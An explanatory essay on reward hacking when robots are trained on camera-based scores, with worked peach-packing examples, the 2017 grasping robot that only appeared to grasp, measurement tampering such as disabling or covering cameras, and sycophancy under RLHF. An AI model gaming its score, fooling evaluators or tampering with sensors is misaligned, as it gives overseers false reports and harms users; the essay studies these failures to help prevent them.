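# When what a camera can see diverges from what the user cares about

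## How a robot is scored from camera images

Engineers often train or test a robot with a score that a person or program assigns from camera images. The robot's user usually cares about more than the images show. A camera above a packing table records where the fruit ended up, but not how hard the gripper squeezed or whether a bruise is forming under the skin. This gap does no harm as long as the results that look good are also good. But training raises a score that depends only on how the results look, so it can teach the robot to produce results that look good but aren't.

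In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human judgements instead of a written formula. One robot was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot instead held its manipulator between the camera and the object, so it "only appeared to be grasping it". To fix this, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the human evaluators to estimate.

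The training method can produce this result without anyone planning it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method in full, though the grasping episode appears only in the post. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell". A neural network called the reward predictor then learns to score each moment of behaviour so that the clips people picked tend to have higher totals. If the first clip's total is x and the second's is y, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ). Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, adjusts the robot's behaviour to raise the predicted score, and the new behaviour supplies new clips.

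Nothing in that loop checks whether the hand is touching the object. If a hand hovering in front of the object looks the same on screen as a hand holding it, both get the same approval, and hovering is easier. More clips from the same camera would only have reinforced the mistake.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the episode in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprises from machine learning. They blame the viewing angle, because the evaluators saw the scene from only one perspective. OpenAI had put more weight on the evaluators themselves, since the method can only be as good as their intuition about what looks correct. The first explanation suggests adding a second camera, while the second suggests preparing the evaluators better.

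### States, observations and scores

The example in this section is a robot that packs peaches into boxes while a camera films it. A few definitions make precise the difference between what the camera can see and what the user cares about. The notation is close to that of *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which studies human judges with a partial view.

- The *state*, s, is everything true of the situation, whether or not any sensor records it. It includes the position of every peach, the force of the grip a moment ago, the bruise and the germs.
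- The *observation*, o = O(s), is what the sensors used for scoring record of that state, such as a video of the packing or only its final frame.
- The *true reward*, R(s), is how good the state is for the user. Say it is 1 for a sound peach in the box and 0 for a bruised one.
- The *score*, r(o), is a number computed from the observation alone. A score used in training is an *observation-based reward*.
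- The *policy*, π, is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions.
- The *return*, G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, adds up the true reward over time. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less.

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. When the engineer cannot compute the state-based reward R(s) and uses the observation-based reward r(o) instead, the search optimizes the wrong return wherever the two rewards differ. They are most likely to differ over a *hidden outcome*, which is something the user cares about that the observation does not determine.

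Christiano and colleagues had a hidden outcome in their own setup. The standard versions of their simulated tasks subtract points for large torques, the turning forces in the robot's joints. A person watching a clip can't see torque directly, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. That was reasonable for a test of learning from human judgement, but it changes R to fit what O can show, and a peach seller can't choose to stop caring about bruises.

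### What the robot senses and what the scorer sees

The usual theory for acting on incomplete information is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) defines a POMDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward, and an *observation kernel* Z(o | s, a), which is the probability of each observation given the state and the action. (O(s) above is the simple case in which each state produces exactly one observation.) The agent never sees the state, so it keeps a *belief state*, which is the probability of every possible state given the agent's past actions and observations. The belief state contains everything about the past that the agent needs to choose the best action.

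In a made-up example, a robot bruises one peach in ten. The peach slips in the gripper on 60 percent of the bruising runs but only 10 percent of the others. The final camera frame may look the same whether or not the peach slipped, but feeling a slip raises the robot's estimate of the probability of a bruise from 0.1 to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09) = 0.4, and feeling no slip lowers it to about 0.05.

In the textbook version of the problem, only the agent has a partial view. The reward depends on the true state and is correct however little the agent can see. Scoring from a camera creates a separate problem, because the judge then has a partial view, which need not match the robot's. For example, the robot may sense forces in its joints that no camera records. Lang and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which the policy has access to the full state and the human judge sees only observations.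 The judge can also see more than the robot, as when the robot works from one wrist camera and the judge has three views of the table.

It is easy to improve a robot's sensors when the problem is how it is scored. A force sensor in the gripper lets the peach robot be gentle, but being gentle won't raise its score if the score still comes from the final frame.

### Partially observed goals

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described this problem early on in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, calling it "partially observed goals". They observed that reinforcement learning research mostly assumes the agent experiences its reward directly, even where it sees only part of everything else. In real tasks, the goal is some change in the outside world, which the agent can confirm only through imperfect perception. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing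 no messes, it can close its eyes. Capping the reward, one of the general remedies they consider, doesn't help here, because an office the robot can't see scores the same as a clean one.

According to the same passage, though, some reward written in terms of actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective. It can be constructed from belief states by giving the agent, after each step, the true reward it should expect given its belief. *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains* (2018) uses this formula to turn a POMDP into a decision process over beliefs. The peach robot would then receive 0.6 after a slip and about 0.95 after a smooth run. The cleaning robot would gain nothing by closing its eyes, because not looking at a mess is no evidence that the mess has gone.

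Amodei and colleagues write that such a reward often involves complicated long-term dependencies and is prohibitively hard to use. *Belief-State Engine* also recounts that finding the exact best policy over beliefs is PSPACE-hard when the task has a fixed length and undecidable when it does not. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE-hard problems are intractable in general.

The equivalent reward is defined in terms of the agent's observations, its actions, and a correct model of how those actions change the world. A scorer that receives only a picture of a full box has neither the actions nor the model, so the result does not guarantee that any function of the picture will be an adequate reward.

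### How a video becomes a reward

Engineers still score from images, mostly because the alternatives are worse. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) explain in *RoboReward* that rewards for real robots usually come either from people who label each attempt by hand, which is slow, or from hand-written reward functions, which are brittle and take a lot of trial and error to tune. In an example from OpenAI's post, its team spent two hours writing a formula for a simulated backflip, and the result was less elegant than the backflip trained on under an hour of human comparisons. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that the effort also has to be repeated for every new task, which is a poor fit for robots meant to do many things. In a simulator, a program can look up where each object is, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Progress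 Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that such a clean readout is seldom available in the real world.

A *visual reward model* is a trained network that takes images and an instruction ("put the peaches in the box") and returns a score for how well the robot did the task. Liang and colleagues survey 114 robotic reward models, some of which also use actions or joint readings, and sort them by what each one estimates.

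The simplest way to score a robot is to check whether the task is done. A *success classifier* learns to do this from examples of finished and unfinished work. Some early versions skipped this training and used CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a caption. The reward was how well the camera image matched the task description. Liang and colleagues warn that a trained classifier can reject only the kinds of failure that its negative examples cover.

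A verdict at the end of a long task gives a robot little to learn from, so many models instead return a *progress score*, which estimates how much of the task is done. Timestamps make the training labels easy to produce. In a recording of a successful attempt that lasts T seconds, the frame at time t gets the label t/T, and the network learns to give high scores to frames that look late in the task. This assumes that progress increases with time, which holds for successful demonstrations but fails as soon as the robot drops something. Even an accurate model may be unable to judge progress from a single frame, because progress depends on what the robot has already done and undone. Zhang and colleagues explain that many models therefore use the video up to the present moment.

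Progress scores also seem easier for robots to learn from than predictions of success or failure. In simulated manipulation tasks, Lee and colleagues trained one network to predict success or failure from full videos and others to predict progress. Robots trained on the predicted progress scores did nearly as well as robots trained on the simulator's own reward, while those trained on the success predictions did significantly worse.

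Newer systems mostly start from a *vision-language model*, a large network already trained on images and text, and have it grade the video against the instruction. The details vary:

- Lee and colleagues' models give a whole attempt a grade from 1 to 5.
- *Robometer* (2026) inserts a marker after each video frame and reads progress and success for that frame from the network's internal activity at that point.
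- *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses separate models for progress between 0 and 1, for completion (0 or 1), and for which of two frames is better. The comparison model has to write a short physical comparison before it gives its verdict.

The training data determine what a low grade means. Robot recordings are mostly successes, so Lee and colleagues create examples of failure from them. They pair a successful video with an instruction the robot did not carry out, or they cut the video off before the end. Both kinds of failure are visible in the video, unlike a run that looks finished but isn't, such as one that ends with a neat box of peaches bruised under the skin.

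### Four ways the score can go wrong

When a camera-based score is too high, the cause may be any of four things, and each calls for a different repair.

The scoring model may misread the image. For example, it may award full marks for packing a peach that is still in plain view on the table. Liang and colleagues collect real robot videos with errors of this kind, such as one where a robot sweeps a rag across a table and stops while the stain is still there. A better model or better training examples can fix this kind of error, which we call a *misreading*.

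The relevant fact may also be missing from the image. A bruise that has not yet changed the skin can't be found in a picture, however skilled the viewer. Detecting it requires other evidence, such as a force reading or a photograph taken two days later. To distinguish missing evidence from misreading, Liang and colleagues have annotators record whether a condition holds and, separately, whether each camera view is enough to judge it.

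A person judging from camera images relies on a belief about what the camera doesn't show, and that belief may be wrong. Lang and colleagues write it as B(s | o), the probability the person gives to each state s after seeing the observation o (they apply it to whole sequences). Suppose two inspectors watch the same video of a slipping peach. One assumes that fruit that looks fine is fine, and grades it 1. The other knows how often a slip means a bruise, and grades it 0.6. Neither has misread the video. Better information about the gripper would correct the first inspector without any new sensor, but it wouldn't tell either inspector which peaches to throw out.

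Instructions can influence these beliefs. Christiano and colleagues told their judges that a pendulum they could see upright was better than one off the edge of the screen, so a robot could not gain by moving out of view. With the 2017 grasping robot, the evaluators probably had both a missing fact and a wrong belief. The image gave little information about depth, and they seem to have assumed that overlap on the screen meant contact. If the depth was clear in the image and they overlooked it, they misread the image. The white lines added to fix the problem would have helped in either case, so their success doesn't show which explanation is right.

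Finally, the system may alter the sensors so that they report a good outcome that did not occur, which is called *measurement tampering*. The formula o = O(s) still holds, since the camera is part of the world and a photograph of perfect peaches taped over the lens is part of the state, but the image no longer gives any information about the real peaches. Amodei and colleagues treat this under a separate heading, "environmental embedding". Any reward has to be computed somewhere physical, and an agent with enough reach could interfere with it there, as when a game-playing system tampers with the sensor that counts its score. Their cleaning robot could hide a mess from a working camera by pushing it under the rug, or it could disable the camera. An inspector who lifts the rug will find the mess, but adding more cameras helps much less when the robot can shut them off.

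## When no score computed from the images can be right

When the images lack a fact that the user cares about, choosing better numbers sometimes fixes the score. In other cases, no score computed from the images can be right. To tell these cases apart, we first need to define what it means for a score to be right.

The strictest standard is that the score matches the true value in every case. This is possible exactly when R(s) is a function of O(s), meaning that any two states that look the same have the same value. The engineer can then give each observation the value its states share. For example, if the user cares only about how many peaches are in the box, and the camera shows all of them, the score can be right every time.

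No score computed from the images can be right for every outcome when there are *indistinguishable outcomes*, which look the same but differ in value. For example, a sound peach and one with a hidden bruise look the same, so they get the same score, which is wrong for at least one of them.

Training can tolerate errors about single peaches, though, because it works with averages over many attempts. The policy with the highest average score only has to be the one with the highest average true value. So we call the observations *inadequate* for a task if there is no score r(o) for which every top-scoring policy is truly best. (The word "every" excludes a constant score, under which all policies tie and training could end with any of them.) Inadequacy depends on what the robot can do as well as on the camera, so a camera that is adequate for one robot can be inadequate for another.

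### When hidden damage does no harm

Let a sound peach in the box be worth 1, a bruised peach in the box −1 (it rots and spoils its neighbours), and a peach left on the table 0. Suppose one peach in ten arrives from the orchard with an invisible bruise, and the robot can't detect these bruises and doesn't cause any. A packed peach is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 on average, however the robot packs it. Scoring every packed peach 0.8 gives the right average for every policy, even though each packed peach is actually worth either 1 or −1.

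Let P(o) be the share of cases that produce observation o under some policy, and let m(o) be the average true value of those cases. The policy's true value is the sum of P(o) × m(o) over all observations, since an overall average is the average of the group averages, weighted by group size. Changing the policy will usually change P(o). If it never changes m(o), the engineer can set the score for each observation, r(o), equal to m(o), and every policy's average score will equal its true value. Calibration normally holds for one policy, but this score is calibrated for all of them, so the policy with the highest average score also has the highest true value.

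Economists rely on the same result when they can't wait for the outcome they care about. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several short-term outcomes into one prediction of a long-term outcome. They prove that a programme's effect on the prediction equals its true long-term effect if, once the short-term outcomes are known, knowing who took part doesn't help predict the long-term one. In the robot's case, the policy corresponds to the programme, the image to the short-term outcomes and the bruise to the long-term outcome. The proof also requires the short-term and long-term outcomes to be related in the same way in the data used for the prediction as in the new trial, so the peaches that an engineer cuts open to calibrate the score must resemble the ones the robot will pack.

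These conditions can hold in practice. A job training programme in Riverside, California, raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues learned the link between early records and nine-year outcomes from three other Californian sites and applied it to Riverside's first six quarters. Their estimate was close to the nine-year effect, with standard errors 35 percent smaller.

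Even a robot that never harms a peach can easily break the conditions, too. Suppose the robot places 99 percent of the peaches it tries to pack, and its gripper can feel softness, so it can leave the orchard-bruised peaches on the table. Every peach it packs is now worth 1, so sorting has a true value of 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, against 0.792 for packing everything. Sorting changes which peaches get packed, but they look the same in the images, so the score still counts each packed peach as 0.8. Sorting therefore scores only 0.713, while packing everything scores 0.792.

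### A gentle grip and a firm grip

Now suppose that the peaches arrive sound and the grip causes the bruises. A gentle grip places 80 percent of peaches in the box and bruises 2 percent of those it places. A firm grip places 99 percent and bruises 40 percent of them. The camera records only whether each peach is in the box. (The numbers are made up.)

A gently packed peach is worth 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average, so the gentle grip has a true value of 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.768 per attempt. The firm grip's true value is 0.99 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.198 per attempt.

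At first the robot uses the gentle grip 95 percent of the time. It packs 80.95 percent of the peaches, with an average true value of 0.7395 per attempt, so the calibrated score for a packed peach is 0.7395 / 0.8095 = 0.9135. The average score per attempt is also 0.7395. An engineer who checked the score against cut-open peaches would find no bias.

If the robot switches entirely to the firm grip, its average score rises to 0.904 while the true value falls to 0.198. The engineer may notice and recalibrate the score. A firmly packed peach is worth 0.2 on average, so the new score is 0.2, which is accurate for the robot's current policy. But recalibrating doesn't help, because the gentle grip would score even lower, at 0.16.

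| Policy | Peaches placed | True value | Average score at 0.9135 per packed peach | Average score at 0.2 per packed peach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gentle grip | 80% | 0.768 | 0.731 | 0.160 |
| Firm grip | 99% | 0.198 | 0.904 | 0.198 |

A judge who knew which grip the robot was using could give 0.96 for a gently packed peach and 0.2 for a firmly packed one, and both policies would get their true values. In the general version that Lang and colleagues consider, a human judge who knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about its effects gives correct feedback on average, even without looking at anything. They call this case unrealistic, and the score also depends on the judge's knowledge of the policy, so it is no longer a function of the observation alone.

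The starting data aren't enough to tell whether there is a problem. Bruised peaches make up 3.5 percent of all attempts, and firmly packed peaches make up 4.95 percent. If nobody recorded which grip packed which peach, the firm grip might have caused all of the bruises or none, so its bruising rate could be anything from 0 to 71 percent. The firm grip is actually better if it bruises fewer than about 11.2 percent of the peaches it places, since 0.99 × (1 − 2 × 0.112) is about 0.768. The data therefore can't settle whether the engineer should want the firm grip.

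The 11.2 percent threshold also shows that the benign condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the firm grip bruised 10 percent, the average value of a packed peach would still differ between the grips. But counting packed peaches would pick the right grip, so the camera would be adequate even though it recorded the same thing as before.

Better statistics won't solve this problem. Athey and colleagues show that when the surrogate may miss part of a programme's effect and the outcome can take any value, the data can't rule out any size of effect. For yes-or-no outcomes they derive limits, much like the range from 0 to 71 percent. In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) extend the method to cases where an unrecorded factor, such as ability or motivation, influences both the short-term and the long-term outcome, but they still have to assume that the treatment affects the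 long-term outcome only through the short-term one. A direct effect can't be estimated if nobody observes the treatment and the long-term outcome together. The bruise in the peach example is a direct effect, because the grip doesn't cause it through anything visible in the picture.

### Why a different score does not help

The engineer could try other scores, say a for a packed peach and b for a peach left on the table. A policy that places a fraction p of the peaches then has an average score of b + p(a − b), which is a straight line in p. If a is larger than b, the firm grip scores highest because it has the highest p. If b is larger, doing nothing scores highest. If they are equal, all policies score the same. The gentle grip has p = 0.8, which lies between 0 for doing nothing and 0.99 for the firm grip, so it is never the single best policy.

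A score that rewards leaving peaches on the table ranks the gentle grip above the firm one. If those were the robot's only two options, this perverse score would work and the camera would count as adequate. But almost any robot can also do nothing, which leaves every peach on the table and so gets the highest score.

Scoring the peaches in batches doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the engineer photographs batches of 100 and gives full marks only to batches with about 80 peaches in the box. Always using the firm grip would then score badly, and so would doing nothing. But the robot could use the firm grip on a random 81 percent of the peaches (80/99, to be exact) and ignore the rest. Each peach would then land in the box with probability 0.8, just as with the gentle grip, and every possible photograph of a batch would be exactly as likely under one policy as under the other. No function of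 the photographs can therefore give the two policies different average scores, even though the true value is 0.16 for the random firm grip and 0.768 for the gentle grip.

### The corner criterion

The same reasoning applies to any number of observations. For each policy, let d(o) be the probability that it produces observation o. (For a task with a score at every step, d(o) is the expected number of times o occurs, with later steps discounted.) The average score is the sum of d(o) × r(o), so it is linear in d. A robot that can choose at random between two policies can achieve any mixture of their distributions. The achievable distributions therefore form a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points.

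A policy can be the unique best under some score only if two things are true:

- Its distribution is a *corner* of this set, meaning that it isn't a mixture of two other achievable distributions.
- No other policy has the same distribution.

To see why, suppose that d = λd₁ + (1 − λ)d₂, with λ strictly between 0 and 1. The policy's average score is then the same weighted average of the other two policies' scores. A weighted average can't be higher than both of its inputs, so at least one of those two policies scores at least as high. Two policies that share a distribution tie under every score. This tie is harmless if they are equally good, but the gentle grip ties with a policy worth about a fifth as much. When the robot has finitely many basic policies and every other policy is a mixture of them, the converse also holds, so each corner has some score that is highest only there.

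This derivation needs only the linearity of the average score, and similar ones appear in work on what rewards can express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer who knows everything about the environment and wants a reward that makes a chosen set of policies better than all others. The reward can depend on the full state and the action, but not on the past. The paper proves that for some tasks no such reward exists. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, because any reward that makes always going left and always going up both optimal also makes some mixtures of the two optimal. The paper also gives an efficient test, based on linear programming, that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Every function of the image is also a function of the state, so a designer who has only a camera can never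 express more than one who knows the full state.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) states the condition geometrically, again for fully observed states. A policy's visit distribution records how often it takes each action in each state. A single reward can keep all acceptable policies above some threshold and all unacceptable ones below it exactly when no mixture of the acceptable policies' visit distributions equals a mixture of the unacceptable policies' visit distributions. The same argument applies with observations in place of visits. Doing nothing and the firm grip can be mixed to give a placement rate of 0.8, so no score separates the gentle grip from both.

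Miura also shows that several rewards, each with its own threshold, can express more than a single reward can. For the peaches, two thresholds could require a placement rate between 75 and 85 percent. The gentle grip meets this requirement and the other two policies don't, but the robot that uses the firm grip on 81 percent of the peaches also meets it.

Contract theory has a similar result about an employer who can't watch a worker and pays by results. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) restates the standard condition that no payment scheme can get the worker to take an action if some mixture of other actions leads to the same distribution of results at a lower cost to the worker. The paper then looks for a way around this. In one example, the action the employer wants costs the worker 3 and produces either of two good results with equal probability. Two easier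 actions cost 1 each; one always produces the first result and the other always produces the second. The employer announces two payment schemes, each paying 6 for a different one of the results and nothing for the other, without revealing which scheme applies. A worker who judges each action by its worst case avoids both easy actions and takes the costly one. But if the worker can flip a coin to choose between the easy actions, this no longer works, just as the batch score fails once the robot can mix doing nothing with the firm grip.

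The user may also want the policy to randomise. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. No reward that depends only on the current state and action makes this the unique best policy, even if the designer sees everything. If a random mix of actions is optimal under such a reward, always playing any one of those actions is optimal too.

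### Ranking every policy correctly

Adequacy concerns only the top of the ranking, and training may stop well before reaching it. A stricter requirement is that no increase in the score lowers the true value. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. One of its examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom, as if there were no camera in the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans or skips each room. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more.

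"Unhackable" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it allows ties. With no camera in the kitchen, the robot's score doesn't drop if it leaves the kitchen dirty. Even this guarantee fails if the robot can randomise. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the user, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1, so the worse policy gets the higher score.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all randomised policies, a score is hackable unless it is constant or ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does. Partly correct scores can be safe only when the robot has a restricted set of policies. For finite sets of policies, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of their theorem. In this version, a safe score that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward exists if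 the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. But that score may depend on the full state, so the theorem doesn't guarantee one that can be computed from images alone. The peach camera records each policy only as a placement rate, so in its images the policies do all lie on one line.

One response to an unobservable reward is to assume the worst. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose rewards are real but sometimes hidden. If an agent can never observe some reward, it can't tell its task from others in which that reward is different, so no learning method can guarantee the best policy. The paper's algorithm finds the policy that would be best if every permanently hidden reward had its lowest possible value. The peach robot would therefore assume that any peach it packs is bruised and leave them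 all on the table, which is safe but worth 0 when 0.768 is available.

### Whole videos, good clues and noisy sensors

Scoring the whole video instead of the final frame can make an inadequate observation adequate, even though the outcome stays hidden. Suppose the video shows how deeply the fingers press into the peach. The engineer can then give 0.96 for a gently packed peach, 0.2 for a firmly packed one and 0 for one left on the table. The bruise is still invisible, but the average value behind each observation no longer depends on how the two grips are mixed. This is the benign case, and always using the gentle grip is a corner of the set of mixtures. Because a score for the whole video can depend on what happened earlier, it can also express Abel and colleagues' task of always moving in one direction.

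The extra frames don't help if the two grips look identical and differ only in motor force. The engineer must also be sure that the robot has no third grip that looks gentle but still bruises the fruit, because such a grip would earn 0.96 per packed peach and bring the problem back.

Even a visible clue that predicts the hidden outcome very well can lead to the wrong choice. In the starting data of the peach example, 95.7 percent of the packed peaches were sound, yet relying on "packed" still led to the wrong grip. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a much worse case in medicine. A drug won approval because it reduced ventricular arrhythmias, irregular heartbeats associated with cardiac death, but later trials found that patients on the drug had a significantly higher risk of cardiac death.

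Predictive accuracy under the old policy is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when a new policy directly affects the clue. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on advertisements, which may predict purchases well as long as the advertisements are informative. Clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding the time people spend on the website would probably reduce the error, since clickbait is less likely to raise both. Several clues are likewise better than one for the robot, as long as it can't easily produce all of them without achieving the outcome.

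Random sensor noise is a much smaller problem, because the engineer can choose scores that correct for it on average. Suppose the camera now picks up a dark mark on 60 percent of bruised peaches and, because of shadows, on 10 percent of sound ones. A single picture is unreliable, but the engineer can give −2.6 for a packed peach with a mark and 1.4 for one without. A sound peach then scores 0.1 × (−2.6) + 0.9 × 1.4 = 1 on average, and a bruised one scores 0.6 × (−2.6) + 0.4 × 1.4 = −1. Every policy, including the gentle and firm grips, therefore gets its true value on average. The engineer needs more data, though, because the score of a single sound peach varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 1.2.

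This works because the two kinds of peach produce marks at different rates, so their averages differ even though their pictures overlap. In general, it's enough to find a score whose average over the noise equals R(s) for every state s. Lang and colleagues prove a similar result for human feedback. If what the judges see differs from the true events only by noise, and the judges reason correctly about that noise, the learner can recover the true return up to a constant from their choices, without knowing what each judge saw.

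The noise has to be out of the robot's control, though. If the robot learns to lay each bruised peach with its bad side down, the camera never detects the bruise. A bruised peach then earns 1.4 every time, which is more than a sound peach earns on average.

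## How training for visible success changes the hidden outcome

A camera that misses bruises does little damage by itself. Suppose the peach robot learned to pack without any score, by copying people who were mostly gentle because they didn't want to spoil the fruit. As before, it starts out using the gentle grip 95 percent of the time. Then the engineers start training it to score 1 point for each peach the camera detects in the box, and nothing in the new training preserves the gentle grip.

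### What has to be true for bruising to increase

The argument that training will increase bruising depends on three premises: a firmer grip places peaches more reliably but bruises them more, the robot can change how hard it grips, and the score counts only placement.

The competition disappears with eggs instead of peaches. Suppose the firm grip breaks 40 percent of the eggs it places and the gentle grip 2 percent, the same rates as for bruises, but a broken egg leaks in front of the camera and scores 0. The firm grip now earns 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 per attempt and the gentle grip 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784, so training favours gentleness without anyone measuring force. Gentle handling will also prevent some damage that the camera can't see, such as hairline cracks. But if a slightly firmer grip cracks shells without making them leak and drops fewer eggs, training will favour that grip.

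The engineers could fit a gripper that can't squeeze hard, so that the robot can't improve placement by sacrificing soundness. The robot can then raise its score only in other ways, such as aiming better. If better aim raises placement from 80 to 99 percent while bruising stays at 2 percent, training on the incomplete score raises the true value from 0.768 to 0.95.

Finally, the engineers could add a penalty for grip force to the score. The firm grip gains 0.19 points per attempt by placing more peaches, so any penalty above 0.19 for using it makes the gentle grip score higher. The extra bruises do 0.76 points of harm to the user per attempt, so a penalty just over a quarter of that size is enough. The force sensor can therefore be quite badly calibrated and still prevent the harm.

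Time can play the same role as force. Wiping the gripper between boxes takes time and leaves no trace in the picture, so a score for peaches packed per hour rewards the robot for skipping it. A score that ignores time removes this incentive but doesn't reward wiping, so the habit may still disappear through changes that don't affect the score.

### How far training moves the robot

If training only maximised the score, the robot would end up always using the firm grip. Engineers often add a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the starting one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* why this is standard for language models. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, and the model loses its fluency and variety.

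Let a be a way of acting, such as a grip, and u(a) its expected score. Let π₀(a) be how often the starting policy uses it and p(a) how often the new policy does. Training then maximises

Σ p(a) u(a) − β KL(p ‖ π₀), where KL(p ‖ π₀) = Σ p(a) ln[p(a) / π₀(a)].

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. A large β means light training. The best policy multiplies the starting frequency of each way of acting by exp(expected score/β):

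p\*(a) = π₀(a) exp(u(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the frequencies add up to 1. To prove this, take logarithms and rearrange to get u(a) = β ln[p\*(a)/π₀(a)] + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves β ln Z − β KL(p ‖ p\*). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is largest, at zero, only when p equals p\*.

Z cancels when we compare two ways of acting. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, states that the ratio of two options' probabilities after training is their starting ratio multiplied by exp(score difference/β). The firm grip's expected score is 0.99 and the gentle grip's is 0.80. At β = 0.1, the odds of a firm grip are therefore (0.05/0.95) × exp(0.19/0.1) = 0.35, or a 26 percent share.

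| Training | Firm grips | Average score | True value | Bruised peaches per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 0.81 | 0.74 | 3.5 |
| β = 1 | 6% | 0.81 | 0.73 | 3.9 |
| β = 0.1 | 26% | 0.85 | 0.62 | 11.5 |
| β = 0.05 | 70% | 0.93 | 0.37 | 28.3 |
| Limit as β approaches 0 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.20 | 39.6 |

An engineer looking only at the average score would see steady improvement. With the eggs, the same rule at β = 0.1 cuts firm grips from 5 percent to 0.8 percent.

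When chance decides part of the result, the exponent must contain the expected score. Applying the formula to whole attempts, including whether the peach slips, would treat luck as something the robot can choose. The formula would then put the firm grip's share at only 6 percent at β = 0.1, because a robot that could choose its luck would have little need for a firm grip.

### Which behaviour grows under light training

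The logarithm of p\*(a) is ln π₀(a) + u(a)/β − ln Z. As 1/β increases, the second term grows at the rate u(a), and ln Z grows at the rate of the policy's current average score. So a way of acting becomes more common exactly when it scores above the current average, which under light training is still the starting policy's average. For the peach robot, that average is 0.8095. The firm grip scores 0.18 above it and becomes more common, while the gentle grip scores 0.01 below it and becomes less common.

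*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to predict which failures a robot will learn from a visual reward model. The paper adds that a behaviour's score should be compared with the average for the attempts it competes with. Suppose half of all peaches roll off the table before the robot can reach them, and those attempts score 0. The overall average is then about 0.4, and both grips score far above it. But neither grip can save those peaches, so the gentle grip still competes only with the firm one and still becomes less common.

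In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) had derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. Under light training, agreement increases if agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under heavier training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can increase agreement even if the average reward for agreeing is lower. Their formula also multiplies the change by the initial shares of answers that agree and that don't, so a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs changes very little at first.

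The formula implies that a robot that never uses the firm grip will never learn it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. But real training adjusts a network's weights, and Luo and colleagues point out that this creates behaviour the starting policy didn't have. They treat the formula as a first-order description of full fine-tuning. It is exact, apart from estimation error, in their simpler setup, where training only chooses among 24 fixed random inputs to a frozen policy.

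Because the average score rises during training, training on the same score can help at first and do harm later. Suppose a clumsier robot fumbles half its attempts for 0 points, uses the gentle grip on 45 percent and the firm grip on 5 percent, for a true value of 0.36. Light training replaces fumbles with both grips, and the true value climbs to about 0.64 near β = 0.24. By then the average score has passed 0.8, so the robot has begun to use the gentle grip less often. With further training, the true value falls to 0.29 at β = 0.05. Bruising increases throughout, even while the true value is rising.

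### Goals that the score leaves out

The peach example has only two grips and one hidden outcome. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about a robot that optimises an incomplete goal. In the paper's model, the user cares about several attributes of the world, but the robot's goal includes only some of them. Increasing any attribute always benefits the user and uses up some of a limited resource. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and the robot keeps optimising until it can do no better on its goal.

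If the world reaches a stable state under this process, every attribute that the goal omits ends up at its lowest level. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resource on one that counts. The lowest level may be tolerable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which the result is disastrous. Roughly, any change to the world, taken far enough, must become either impossible or bad for the user. For any level of utility, however low, the robot will then end up below it if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are a typical reason the condition holds. In their example, a recommender system optimises advertising revenue and engagement quality but not the diversity of content or the community's well-being. The user's total utility rises at first and then falls, as with the clumsy robot.

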